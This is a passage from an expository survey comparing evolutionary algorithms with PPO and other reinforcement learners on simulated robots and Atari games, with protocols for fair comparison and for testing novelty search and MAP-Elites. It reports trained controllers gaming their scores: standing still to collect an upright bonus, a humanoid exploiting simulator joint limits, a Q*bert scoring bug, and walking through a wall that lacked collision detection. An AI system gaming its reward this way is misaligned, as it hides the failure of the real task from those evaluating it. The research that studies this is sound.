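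Both problems depend on the encoding, the way a list of numbers becomes behaviour. Salimans and colleagues found that in some video games, random changes to a standard network tended to produce players that repeated one action whatever they saw. An extra normalisation step made the networks more sensitive to the image and improved exploration. For simulated hopping and swimming, they restricted each component of the command to ten possible values, because smoothly varying commands sometimes changed too little when the weights changed. They did this only for the evolution strategy, so if the two methods had produced different hopping gaits, the cause could have been the restriction rather than the search.

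PPO also requires a controller for which the program can calculate how each weight affects the probability of an action. Evolution requires only a score, so it can search over if-then rules or add and remove connections in a network. A learner can also search over such controllers by choosing the whole controller as a single action, as in the 54-setting example, but it then loses the advantage of step-by-step credit.

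The two kinds of search also differ in how easily they can change the robot's body. A learning algorithm could choose leg lengths at the start of each episode and adjust its choices according to the score. Adding a leg is harder for a learning algorithm, because it changes the number of sensors and motors and therefore the shape of the network. An evolutionary algorithm can make that change in one mutation.

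| Feature | Essential to evolution? | Can a learner borrow it? | What to do in a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the parameters | Some inherited variation is; averaging over it is not | Yes | Vary the noise separately, and test the final controllers without it |
| Selection by total score | Yes | Yes, with one reward at the end | Use the same task measure, and try more than one reward timing |
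| Population | No | Yes, by training several networks | Count every controller and every run |
| Recombination | No | Yes, in a hybrid | Repeat the evolution without it |
| Encoding | No particular one | Mostly, if the program can calculate action probabilities | Use the same network, inputs and command values |
| Changing body | No | Partly | Fix the body, or let both methods change it |

### Evolution as a form of learning

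There is also a mathematical argument that evolution cannot find anything that learning cannot. In *Evolvability*, Valiant (2009) treats evolution as a restricted kind of learning in which only the total score guides the changes.

In this model, a creature observes n yes-or-no conditions and makes a yes-or-no response, each coded as +1 or −1. For a hexapod, the conditions might be which feet are on the ground, and the response whether to lift a leg. An ideal function f gives the best response to each combination of conditions x, and the creature's current rule is r. Its performance is the sum, over all combinations, of

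f(x) × r(x) × D(x)

where D(x) is how often combination x occurs. A rule that agrees with the ideal 90% of the time scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

In each generation, the algorithm tests a limited number of mutated rules on a limited sample of situations. If any mutants beat the current rule by a set margin, the algorithm adopts one of them. Otherwise it keeps the current rule or moves to another that performs about equally well. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any ideal function in the class, from any starting rule, with high probability and realistic resources. The numbers of generations, mutants and trials must grow no faster than a polynomial such as n², where n is the number of conditions, instead of doubling with every added condition.

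Valiant proved that when all combinations are equally common, evolution can find rules such as "lift the leg if feet 1 and 4 are both down". It cannot efficiently find parity rules, which depend on whether an odd number of conditions in some hidden group are true. A parity rule based on the wrong group agrees with the right one exactly half the time, so it scores zero no matter how much the two groups overlap. With 20 conditions there are about a million possible groups, and the score doesn't help the algorithm narrow them down before it tests the right one. A learner that sees individual examples can treat each one as an equation and usually solve for the group with a few more than 20 examples.

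Everything evolvable in this model is therefore learnable, but some learnable things are not evolvable. This is the opposite of the idea that evolution finds what learning would miss. In *The Learning Power of Evolution*, Feldman and Valiant remark that it is tempting to look for "some mystical extra power in evolution", but that attempts to find one have not succeeded.

Feldman then showed that evolution is equivalent to a specific kind of learning, in which the learner proposes functions and is told approximately how strongly each correlates with the ideal one, but never sees individual examples. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states that a class of functions is evolvable if and only if a learner of this kind can learn it. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to ideal functions that slowly change.

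These theorems concern what some algorithm could do, so they do not predict how a particular program will behave. Feldman's proof builds an evolutionary algorithm to match a given learner, and its mutations need not resemble those a roboticist would use. PPO also differs from the restricted learner in the theorem because it uses rewards from individual steps. The model assumes one ideal response to each situation, whereas a walking robot sends a sequence of continuous commands and may have many good gaits. Two hexapods can earn the same score with a tripod walk and a sideways shuffle, and the theorems do not show which of these a search will find first. Within the tasks they cover, the theorems are evidence against the claim that no learner could find what evolution finds, but how often PPO finds the sideways shuffle has to be measured by experiment.

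## Running a fair comparison on the same robot

To find out how often evolution and PPO each produce a sideways shuffle, a team has to train both on the same robot and count the gaits. This is harder than it sounds, because each method usually comes with its own network, its own score and its own way of counting effort. For the simulated hexapod, a fair comparison could go like this:

1. Fix the body, sensors, simulator and number of commands per second. Use one design of controller for both methods, with the same inputs, outputs and number of weights. PPO also needs a critic, but the critic does not control the robot.
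2. Give both methods the same number of simulated time steps. Record the computing time too, and the score throughout training as well as at the end.
3. Spend equal effort tuning each method's settings. Then start again with new random seeds, so that lucky tuning runs do not count.
4. Train both methods on a shared score, on a score tuned for evolution and on a score tuned for PPO.
5. Test every final controller on one task measure, such as metres walked, from the same starting positions and with any exploration noise switched off.
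6. Sort the gaits blind and count every run, as when testing a forecast.

Whether two methods are given equal steps or equal computation can decide which one wins. Milano and Nolfi cite a 2016 comparison in which TRPO, the forerunner of PPO, beat an evolution strategy called CMA-ES on 11 of 12 simulated control tasks when both had the same number of steps. But TRPO needs more computation per step. Salimans and colleagues later compared TRPO with their own evolution strategy using equal computation, and the two did about equally well.

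### Parking in one spot

Milano and Nolfi compared the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues with PPO, and described the trained controllers' behaviour as well as their scores. Their clearest example comes from two Atari games, in which both methods trained the same standard type of network for 10 million steps. The games were Centipede, where the player shoots at a creature winding down the screen, and Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks.

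In both games, the evolution strategy moved the player to one spot and kept it there for most of the game. PPO's players moved about and, in Breakout, learned to meet the ball in different places. Staying in one spot worked very well in Centipede, where the evolution strategy averaged 26,047 points over ten runs and PPO averaged 4,182, but badly in Breakout, where the evolution strategy averaged 30 and PPO averaged 350.

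The 2024 journal version covers 21 games, again with ten runs of each method. PPO did significantly better in eight and the evolution strategy in six. Milano and Nolfi attribute PPO's wins to more elaborate behaviour, and all but one of the evolution strategy's wins to simple behaviour that PPO did not find. They attribute the remaining win, in Venture, to the long delay between an action and its reward.

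The maps of where the players spent their time come from five runs of each method. If all five evolved players parked and none of PPO's did, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.008, so the methods almost certainly differ in how often they park in these two games. It is less clear how far this extends to the other games, because the descriptions of behaviour there don't include counts.

### "Unavailable" or "unlikely"

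Milano and Nolfi draw the stronger conclusion that simple strategies of this kind are not available to PPO at all. They argue that parking requires exact commands and that PPO's random actions would keep knocking the player off its spot.

That conclusion depends on the noise being permanent, but they also note that it usually shrinks during training. In an Atari game, PPO's network gives each joystick action a probability, and the probability of staying put can come very close to 1. Their set-up included a small reward for randomness in these games, which discourages near-certain actions without ruling them out. For a robot, PPO's network outputs the centre of a bell curve for each motor command, and a team can use just the centre once training ends. PPO can then in principle reach any controller that evolution can reach with the same network.

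Learners with noisy actions have also learned to stand still. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), a score of −1 on the simulated hopper and walker means that the controller learned to balance while standing but not to walk. The natural gradient, an older method, never produced a gait that moved forward on either robot. Godin-Dubois, Yaman and Kononova trained a four-legged robot on a score that penalised large motor commands (*Benefits of Low-Cost Bio-Inspiration in the Age of Overparametrization*, 2026). PPO's networks learned to move very little, as did most of the networks trained by CMA-ES.

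Still, the noise may make some strategies hard for PPO to find. Suppose parking helps only if the player stays put for 200 decisions in a row. If the untrained network makes a random move one time in ten, the chance of this is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion, so parking would almost never be rewarded early in training. Once the noise falls to one random move in 1,000, the chance is 82%, but by then PPO might have settled on chasing the ball. Real games are less all-or-nothing than this example, but it shows how a strategy can be possible at the end of training and still be very unlikely to emerge.

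"Unlikely" is therefore the better word, but five PPO runs without parking are too few to show how unlikely parking is. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be anything up to 45%.

A team could test directly whether parking is available to PPO by copying an evolved controller's weights into PPO's network, setting the noise low and continuing training with PPO. If the player kept parking, the strategy would be available to PPO, but PPO would be failing to reach it from an ordinary start. If PPO abandoned parking even in Centipede, where parking scores higher, Milano and Nolfi's claim would look much stronger.

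### A bonus for staying upright

On simulated walkers, the choice of score mattered as much as the method. Milano and Nolfi trained two simple robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, with and without a bonus for staying upright. They ran each combination ten times and measured how far the trained robots travelled over five episodes. They also tested two other reinforcement learners: TD3, whose controller is deterministic, and SAC, which earns extra reward for varied actions.

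| Method | Reward for progress only | With a bonus for staying upright |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy | Walks or hops | Stands still |
| PPO | Falls after a few steps | Travels further |
| TD3 | Fails on the walker and in some hopper runs | Travels further |
| SAC | Succeeds in most runs | About the same on average |

A team that tested only with the bonus would conclude that evolution cannot make these robots walk, and a team that tested only without it would conclude that PPO cannot. PPO does not always need the bonus, however. On a third robot, which had to cross difficult ground, all four methods learned to walk without the bonus and travelled less far with it.

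Milano and Nolfi think the noise is probably part of the explanation, because a robot that receives large random commands has to learn to stay up before it can learn to walk. But of the other two learners, TD3 still needed help even though its controller is deterministic and adds some noise only while exploring, and SAC mostly did not need help even though its controller is noisy. They conclude that the methods must also differ in how well they explore.

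The networks also differed in size. According to the appendix of the 2022 preprint, the evolved hoppers and walkers had one layer of 64 neurons, while PPO's had two layers of 256. For a hopper with 15 inputs and three motors, that is about 1,200 weights in the evolved network and 71,000 in PPO's. Comparing results with and without the bonus within each method is still sound, because the network stayed the same when the score changed. But the difference between the methods could come partly from network size.

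An earlier experiment shows that robots can score highly despite this failure. In *Efficacy of Modern Neuro-Evolutionary Strategies for Continuous Control Optimization*, Pagliuca, Milano and Nolfi (2019) trained five simulated robots with a standard score designed for reinforcement learning, with ten runs per method. The evolution strategy outscored PPO on four of the five, but PPO's robots walked much better. Most of the evolved robots held a posture without moving.

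This is because an early, clumsy walk could score less than standing still. On the four simpler robots, the bonus was 1 point per time step and an episode lasted up to 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still could collect 1,000 points. If progress earns one point per step at 1 m/s, a robot that walked at that speed and fell after 400 steps would collect only 800 points, before penalties for effort.

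Pagliuca and colleagues then designed scores for the evolution strategy. Rewarding progress alone was enough for the hopper and the two-legged walker. The other robots needed more terms, including a bonus of 0.01 for the four-legged one. With that bonus, standing still for a whole episode earns 10 points, and the interrupted walk earns 404. The evolved robots now walked well in most runs. PPO did poorly with the new scores on every robot except the humanoid, either because it never started to improve or because training became unstable.

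The humanoid's score had needed the most fixes. With the simpler scores, evolution produced unrealistic jumps. The robot pushed its joints past their limits for several steps and then reversed its motors, adding their force to the force the simulator was using to push the joints back. Pagliuca and colleagues stopped this with another penalty. A team that counts surprises only under the final score would miss this exploit, so it should also record every earlier version of the score and how the robots behaved under it.

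Milano and Nolfi conclude that comparing methods without optimising the score for each one can be useless. That is right if the aim is to find out which method can make the robot walk further. But if each method trains only on its own score, a difference in gait could come from either the method or the score. Training both methods on all the scores separates the two effects, and judging the results by a common measure such as distance keeps a motionless robot from winning.

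### Different conditions for different candidates

Randomness in the test conditions can also favour one method. Milano and Nolfi trained players for a simple volleyball game against a fixed opponent, with ten runs per method. The ball started each episode with a random direction and speed. PPO quickly produced good players, and the evolution strategy failed.

An untrained player's score depends mostly on where the ball happens to go. A slightly worse copy of the controller can outscore a better one by receiving easier balls, and the evolution strategy then updates the controller in the wrong direction. PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from the score, and an easy ball raises both, so most of the luck cancels out.

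Milano and Nolfi then changed the game so that every second episode repeated the previous launch at the same speed but in the opposite direction. The range of launches was as wide as before, but luck mattered less, and the evolution strategy learned to play. They also changed the algorithm, which tests its altered copies in pairs with opposite changes, so that both members of a pair received the same balls. This version did significantly better than the original (p < 0.01).

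A team evolving hexapod controllers could create the same handicap by generating new rough ground for every trial. If evolution then produced only a cautious shuffle, the unfair test might be the cause. The team could avoid this without extra effort by testing both candidates in each pair on the same ground.

### MAP-Elites and PPO on one hexapod

Brych and Cully (2020), in *Competitiveness of MAP-Elites against Proximal Policy Optimization on locomotion tasks*, come closest to the protocol. They used a simulated hexapod with 18 joints and scored it by the distance it walked in five seconds. Their evolutionary method was MAP-Elites, which here kept the best controller for each pattern of foot contact. Both methods trained networks from the same range of sizes, and the team rewrote PPO's code to use the same simulator.

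They also tuned both methods. In the first experiment, they tried 370 combinations of settings for PPO and 220 for MAP-Elites, then repeated the most promising ones 20 times each in longer runs. Over the whole project, PPO received 620 billion simulated time steps and MAP-Elites 500 billion, so PPO did not lose because it got less tuning or training.

In the first experiment, the controller received only the time within a one-second cycle. MAP-Elites reached a median of 3 m and PPO 1.5 m (p = 0.00014). In the second experiment, the controller received the 18 joint angles, and the medians rose to about 6.9 m for MAP-Elites and 6.6 m for PPO (p = 0.0006).

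The gap fell from twofold to less than 5%, which suggests that the first set-up suited PPO badly. If the critic also received only the time, its input would have been the same whether the robot was upright or on its back, and its predictions would have been of little use. The second experiment also ran about six times as long, so the added joint angles may not explain the whole change.

Even the ranking of the two methods depended on when training stopped. With joint angles as input, the typical PPO setting was ahead after 75 million steps, but the typical MAP-Elites setting was ahead after 533 million.

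The gaits are more relevant to the question of surprise. Without joint angles, PPO's hexapod quite often flipped onto its back and walked upside down, which worked because the robot's lower legs extend above its knees. In one MAP-Elites gait, the robot tried to walk on two legs. With joint angles, PPO produced a fast gallop and MAP-Elites a tiptoe walk. The flipped hexapod is a standard anecdote about evolution, but here reinforcement learning produced one while optimising only for distance, without being told to look for unusual foot contacts.

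Brych and Cully named these gaits from observation and did not count them, so we cannot work out a rate from "quite often". They also limited the networks to between 64 and 282 weights. This is fair in that the limits were equal, but PPO normally trains much larger networks. A second comparison at a size that suits PPO would show whether the result depends on network size.

### Varying the size of the controller

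Godin-Dubois and colleagues varied the size of the network controlling a robot with four legs and eight joints. The networks had zero to two hidden layers, with up to 128 neurons in each. CMA-ES tested 10,000 candidates for 200 time steps each, and PPO received the same total of two million steps. The researchers ran each condition ten times and repeated the experiment with three scores.

No single score would have compared PPO and CMA-ES fairly. When the score was speed alone, PPO's best network scored about 3% higher than the best one from CMA-ES. When the score rewarded a steady gait at a target speed, CMA-ES did 13% better. With the penalty on large commands, CMA-ES produced useful walking only from networks with no hidden layer, and PPO produced almost no useful walking.

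Godin-Dubois and colleagues note that PPO needed nearly 50 times as many parameters as the evolved network (10,065 against 216) for its 3% advantage in speed. But PPO's total includes the critic, which has no role after training. For an engineer choosing what to install on a robot, the relevant figure is the 5,256 weights in the part that moves the robot, about 24 times as many as in the evolved network.

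The budgets were equal but small. Brych and Cully's longer runs lasted 800 times as many steps, and the ranking of their methods changed during those runs. Godin-Dubois and colleagues also used recommended or default settings without tuning them for this robot, so their results show what a user would get from standard software rather than the best either method can do.

They also compared gaits, which few studies do. They fitted a sine wave to each foot's movement and recorded its size, speed, timing and midpoint, the same four quantities that described the waves driving the Mantis hexapod's joints. This gave 16 behaviour descriptors across the four feet. They then compressed these into two dimensions and plotted every controller.

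The networks, whether trained with PPO or CMA-ES, covered a wider area of the plot than the study's other type of controller, a set of linked oscillators that naturally produce rhythm. CMA-ES also trained the oscillators, so comparing them with the CMA-ES networks isolates the form of the controller, which clearly affected the variety of gaits. It is harder to judge whether PPO and CMA-ES differ from each other, because the plot's two dimensions capture only 48% of the variation and the team reports no test of the difference.

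Foot timings of 1° and 359° are almost identical, but as plain numbers they look far apart. And if one recording starts half a second later than another, all four timings change even if the gait is the same. Using the differences in timing between feet, and treating them as angles, would avoid both problems.

Measurements like these can distinguish controllers that have the same score. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) reports two evolved driving programs that both completed 100% of a track. The paper describes one program's driving as flawed and likely to fail on new tracks, which was visible only in its path along the road.

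### Differences within each family

Even a perfect comparison of PPO with one evolution strategy would cover only two algorithms, and the result might not hold for the broader families they belong to. Pagliuca and colleagues also ran four evolution strategies on a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah. The strategy from Salimans and colleagues averaged 6,557 points over 20 runs, and CMA-ES averaged 3,006. A team that had picked CMA-ES to represent evolution would have reported a much weaker result.

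Small details can cause such differences. Salimans and colleagues' strategy tests its altered copies in opposite pairs. Pagliuca (2026), in *Enhancing Performance of Evolutionary Strategies with Symmetric Sampling (Furthermore, Weight Decay)*, added this pairing to CMA-ES and two other strategies, and reports that it improved all three on the half-cheetah and the hopper.

Reinforcement learners also differ from one another in how their robots move. *GPO* (2026) compares PPO with a new learner on a four-legged robot and a hexapod. PPO's robots moved their joints more erratically and tended to use their legs unevenly when the reward did not discourage it. If an evolved hexapod walked more evenly than PPO's, that alone would not point to evolution as the cause, since the new reinforcement learner also produced a more even gait than PPO.

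A single method can also produce very different gaits from run to run. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes an entry to a competition in which a simulated person with an artificial leg had to follow a changing target speed. PPO produced two controllers with similar scores. One turned around in its first few steps and then walked backwards. The other hopped on the healthy leg and used the artificial one for balance.

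The backward walk is notable because Salimans and colleagues had seen such gaits from their evolution strategy but never from TRPO. It shows that backward walking is not unique to evolution, though it does not refute their observation, because the body and the score were different here. To attribute a gait to a family of algorithms, a team would need to test at least two algorithms from each family and find larger differences between the families than within them.

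### The Q*bert bug

In Q*bert, an Atari game, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained players with a very simple evolution strategy. One player completed the first level and then hopped about, seemingly at random. The platforms blinked and the player gained close to a million points, but the game did not move on to the second level. Lehman and colleagues add that the previous record was about 24,000, and that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

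Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained only evolution strategies, so their experiment cannot show whether evolution found something reinforcement learning had missed for years. Published reinforcement learning results cannot provide that comparison. *Rainbow* (2017), for example, reports an average of 33,818 points for a strong reinforcement learner, but from separate runs with other settings.

The score is one of those settings. Researchers often clip the rewards in Atari games when they train a learner, so that a large reward counts no more than a small one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip rewards, and observed that their players focused on high-value events, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. A learner with clipped rewards would have had less reason to pursue a sudden large gain in points.

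The bug was also rare for evolution. It appeared in one of three runs with the same settings, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%. Even the network that had found it scored low in 22 of 30 test games. When Milano and Nolfi later ran PPO and the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues ten times each on Q*bert, they averaged 5,488 and 3,183. One run near a million would have raised the average of ten to around 100,000, so presumably neither method found the bug. These runs were probably much shorter, though.

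Learners do find bugs in games when they can reach them. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a learner learned to walk through a wall that had no collision detection. A scripted character on the same map followed its planned route and never used the shortcut. This is a fairer comparison than the Q*bert case because both characters faced the same faulty wall, but it compares learning with programming, not with evolution.

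A fair Q*bert experiment would train PPO and the evolution strategy on the same version of the game, for the same number of steps, with rewards clipped for both or for neither. The team would count the runs in which the platforms blink, because scores near a million are unreliable. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) found that in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender the software subtracts a million points when the player reaches a million, so a nearly perfect player can record a lower score than a weaker one.

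If PPO never triggered the bug, the team could restart it from a saved game just before the platforms began to blink. If PPO then learned to exploit the bug, its earlier failures would show only that it rarely reaches that point in the game.

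## Testing whether novelty needs a mechanism of its own

Some searches reward a controller for behaving unlike earlier ones, and they often find odd gaits. The reward may not be the cause, because a six-legged body allows so many strange movements that almost any search will produce some. To find out what the reward adds, a team has to run the same search without it.

### A removal test

For the simulated hexapod, the test needs four sets of runs, with the same number of simulated walks in each:

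1. The full search, which breeds from the controllers with the most unusual behaviour.
2. The same search, but breeding from the controllers that walk furthest.
3. The same search, but choosing parents at random. Controllers still inherit and mutate, but no behaviour has an advantage.
4. Random controllers, with no inheritance.

The team then sorts the results blind and counts the distinct behaviours in each set. The random controllers provide the baseline, which is the variety that the body, the form of the controller and the ground produce without any search.

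A search that returns 10,000 controllers will show more kinds of behaviour than one that returns 20 winners, so the team should draw equal-sized samples from each set. A hexapod that lies on its back twitching one leg also counts as distinct from every walker, so the team should count the behaviours both with and without requiring a minimum distance travelled.

### Novelty search

Novelty search selects without regard to the task. Lehman and colleagues trace the idea to a surprise Kenneth Stanley had while breeding pictures on a website, choosing the parents by how they looked. The eyes of an alien face moved down and began to look like the wheels of a car, and he soon had a picture of a car without having aimed for one.

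Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, turned this into an algorithm:

1. Run every controller in the population and record its behaviour descriptor, such as the place where the robot stops.
2. For each controller, find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
3. Calculate the controller's novelty, ρ, as the average distance to those k behaviours.
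4. Add the controller to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
5. Breed from the most novel controllers and go back to step 1.

As a formula, the novelty of behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest behaviours and dist is any measure of how much two behaviours differ. Suppose k is 3. A robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 m from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of 2 m, while one that stops in a crowded corner, 10, 20 and 30 cm from its neighbours, has a novelty of 0.2 m. The archive discourages the search from returning to places that the current population has left. The program still checks whether any robot has done the task, so that it knows when to stop, but doing the task earns a robot no extra offspring.

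Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated robot in a maze. The ordinary search scored the robot by how close it finished to the goal, and novelty search used its final position as the descriptor. Both versions used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. A third version chose parents at random. The table gives the number of runs that solved each maze.

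| Maze | Selecting for novelty | Selecting for closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

In the hard maze, dead ends lead towards the goal, and a robot that takes the right path must first move away from the goal. Selecting for closeness to the goal therefore filled the population with robots stuck in dead ends, and did no better than choosing parents at random. NEAT already protects unusual networks from competition, so variety in the networks was not enough without variety in where the robots went.

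One objection is that the score was poor. If it had measured the remaining distance along the corridors instead of in a straight line, every step along the right path would have raised it, and ordinary selection might have solved the maze easily. Lehman and Stanley answer that designers can write such a score only if they already know the route, and for ambitious tasks they do not. That is a good reason to use novelty search on a task nobody understands, but it does not apply to a hexapod on a flat floor, where walking further is nearly always better.

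Novelty search rarely solved the maze after two outer walls were removed. A robot could then be novel just by heading into the empty space in a slightly different direction from the last one, without learning anything about corridors. The choice of descriptor also mattered. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its score, novelty search solved the enclosed hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different corridors could be equally far from the goal and so have the same score.

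Lehman and Stanley then tried a harder task, getting a simulated two-legged robot to walk without information about its balance. Each robot's descriptor was its position at every second of a 15-second trial. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 m on average, against 2.88 m when selecting for distance. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 m, and the best from selecting for distance travelled 6.8 m. Four-fifths of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait. More than 40% of the distance runs ended with a movement of fewer than four steps, presumably because an early attempt at stepping usually ends in a fall. They did not repeat the random-selection control for this task, so part of the improvement may have come from dropping a misleading score rather than from rewarding novelty.

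Both experiments measure success at a task. They are strong evidence that selecting for novelty can solve problems that selecting for a misleading score cannot, but they do not measure how many kinds of walk each search found.

### MAP-Elites and the hexapod that walked on its elbows

Novelty search stops rewarding a good walker once enough others walk the same way, whereas MAP-Elites keeps the best example of each kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents MAP-Elites as a way to map what is possible, while an ordinary search may return one good solution and reveal little about the alternatives.

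Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used it on a hexapod with 18 motors. Its controller had 36 parameters, and its score was the distance walked in five simulated seconds. Six descriptors recorded the share of time each foot spent on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. This gave a map of 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, which the program filled as follows:

1. It simulated 400 random controllers and placed each in the cell that matched its foot contacts. If two landed in the same cell, it kept the faster.
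2. It picked a filled cell at random, copied the controller there, and gave each parameter a 5% chance of changing.
3. It simulated the copy and found the cell that matched its behaviour, which was often not its parent's cell.
4. It stored the copy if that cell was empty or held a slower controller, and went back to step 2.

After 40 million simulated walks, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held roughly 13,000 gaits. Not all of these count as separate surprises, since neighbouring cells may differ only in how long one foot stays on the ground.

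One cell was for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team thought it was impossible to fill. The program filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the flip itself did not count. The team had in effect made a forecast, and any team that uses a map can do the same with little effort by marking the cells it expects to stay empty.

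MAP-Elites helped because the elbow-walker did not have to compete with faster gaits that used the feet. But this protection may not have been necessary. Brych and Cully's PPO-trained hexapod also walked upside down, although PPO had no map cells to fill and no reward for being different. The map did make elbow-walking easy to notice, because the gait appeared in a cell that was supposed to be impossible to fill.

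Cully and colleagues also ran the random baseline. They gave MAP-Elites and random sampling 20 million simulated walks each, and repeated this eight times.

| Median result | MAP-Elites | Random controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled | 12,968 (83%) | 8,624 (55%) |
| Average speed of stored gaits | 0.22 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Fastest gait | 0.40 m/s | 0.21 m/s |

Random controllers filled two-thirds as many cells as MAP-Elites. Most of the variety in foot contact therefore came from the robot's body and the form of its controller. MAP-Elites mainly made the gaits faster. Many of the random gaits would probably have failed a minimum-distance rule.

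### Using the variety to recover from damage

The map was meant to help a damaged robot. When the physical hexapod's speed drops, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed in the map. It measures the result, revises the predictions for that gait and similar ones, and tries the next most promising gait. It stops when a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait in the map.

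Cully and colleagues tested the robot with four kinds of damage: one leg shortened by half, one leg without power, one leg missing, or two legs missing. With a standard hand-designed tripod gait, the damaged robot walked at 0.03 to 0.05 m/s. With the map, it typically found a gait of 0.17 to 0.24 m/s after about eight trials, in just over a minute, without being told what was broken.

The team tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time in simulation. With 17 trials and one leg missing, the full method reached 0.26 m/s. Trying gaits from the map at random reached 0.21 m/s. Two standard learning methods that searched the 36 parameters without the map reached only 0.04 and 0.02 m/s.

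This result is weaker evidence for collecting diverse gaits than it looks, because removing the map also removed 40 million simulated walks of preparation. A fairer control would use those 40 million walks for an ordinary evolutionary search for speed, then let the damaged robot choose among the resulting controllers. None of the team's five variants did this. Ordinary evolution would probably do worse, because its final population tends to contain many versions of one gait that all need the same legs, but how much worse is unknown.

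The variety also has to include the behaviours that recovery requires. In a second experiment, a robot arm with eight joints had to drop a ball into a bin, and its map had one cell for each place the gripper could reach. The arm always succeeded with 12 of 14 kinds of damage. With the other two, it reached the bin in only 60% and 80% of runs, because the map lacked the postures it needed. The descriptors recorded only the gripper's final position, not how the arm reached it.

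### What reinforcement learners use instead

Reinforcement learners have their own ways of encouraging variety. The simplest is an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the choice of action unpredictable. The entropy of a choice is

H = −Σ p(a) log p(a)

where p(a) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over all the actions. Two equally likely actions have an entropy of 0.69, and two with probabilities of 99% and 1% have an entropy of 0.056. The bonus discourages a learner from settling on one action too early. It does not reward a new gait, however, and a hexapod could collect it at every step by doing a slightly shaky tripod walk.

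Curiosity rewards are based on situations instead of actions. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, describe two common kinds, one for reaching situations the learner has rarely visited and one for reaching situations it predicts badly. Delarboulas, Schoenauer and Sebag (2010), in *Open-Ended Evolutionary Robotics*, used a related measure inside an evolutionary algorithm. They grouped a robot's sensor and motor readings into distinct states and calculated entropy from the share of time the robot spent in each. A robot that never moves stays in one state and scores 0, while one that divides its time equally among eight states scores 2.08.

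They compared curiosity with novelty search in Lehman and Stanley's mazes, with 11 runs of each and 2,000 controllers per run. The result depended on which controllers they counted. In the medium maze, the 100 best controllers from novelty search visited 21% of the floor at least ten times, and the 100 best from curiosity visited 13%. When they counted every controller the searches tried, the figures were 49% for novelty search and 55% for curiosity. By that count, even a search using an ordinary score for moving about without hitting obstacles did better than novelty search.

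Curiosity depends heavily on the surroundings. Delarboulas and colleagues point out that a robot in an empty area experiences only one state, and that a robot with a single touch sensor can experience only two, so the measure does little to encourage exploration in either case. It can also reward a robot for dancing in front of a wall. Novelty search had failed for a similar reason when the maze lost its outer walls, as both methods needed surroundings in which acting differently leads to useful outcomes.

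The closest counterpart to a quality-diversity map is skill discovery, in which one network learns many behaviours without any task reward. The best-known method comes from Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill number z, say from 1 to 50, and gives it to the controller. A second network, the discriminator, tries to work out the number from the robot's situation s. The reward is

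log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct number, and p(z) is the probability of drawing it, here 1/50. If the discriminator can only guess, the reward is 0. If it is certain and correct, the reward is log 50, or about 3.9. The controller therefore learns to make each skill recognisable, while an entropy bonus keeps its actions varied. Simulated robots learned to run forwards, run backwards and do flips in this way.

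The discriminator replaces the behaviour descriptor, so the team does not have to decide in advance what counts as different. But the skills only need to be distinguishable, so a hexapod could earn the full reward by holding 50 different poses. To run the removal test here, a team would train 50 separate networks on distance alone, using the same total number of steps, and count the gaits in each set.

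### Combining the methods

Several systems combine evolutionary search with learning. Batra and colleagues' hip-walking humanoid, for example, came from a mix of PPO and quality-diversity search. A strange gait in such a system could come from either part, so a team has to remove each in turn to find out which one produced it. The team also has to count all the simulated practice, because the benefit of learning can disappear when measured per evaluation, as it did in *Generational Replacement*.

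Other recent work changes where the variations come from. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search* (2025), a language model that can also interpret images proposes new versions of a control program, which older systems produce by random mutation. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) uses language to direct a search for a collection of manipulation skills.

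A language model can generate sensible changes to a program that random edits would almost never produce. However, because it learned from human writing, its changes may lean towards what people already expect. It is an open question whether using a model leads to more or fewer unanticipated behaviours. A team could test this by replacing the model's changes with random edits, keeping everything else the same, and comparing both sets of results with a written forecast.

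### Competition between evolved robots

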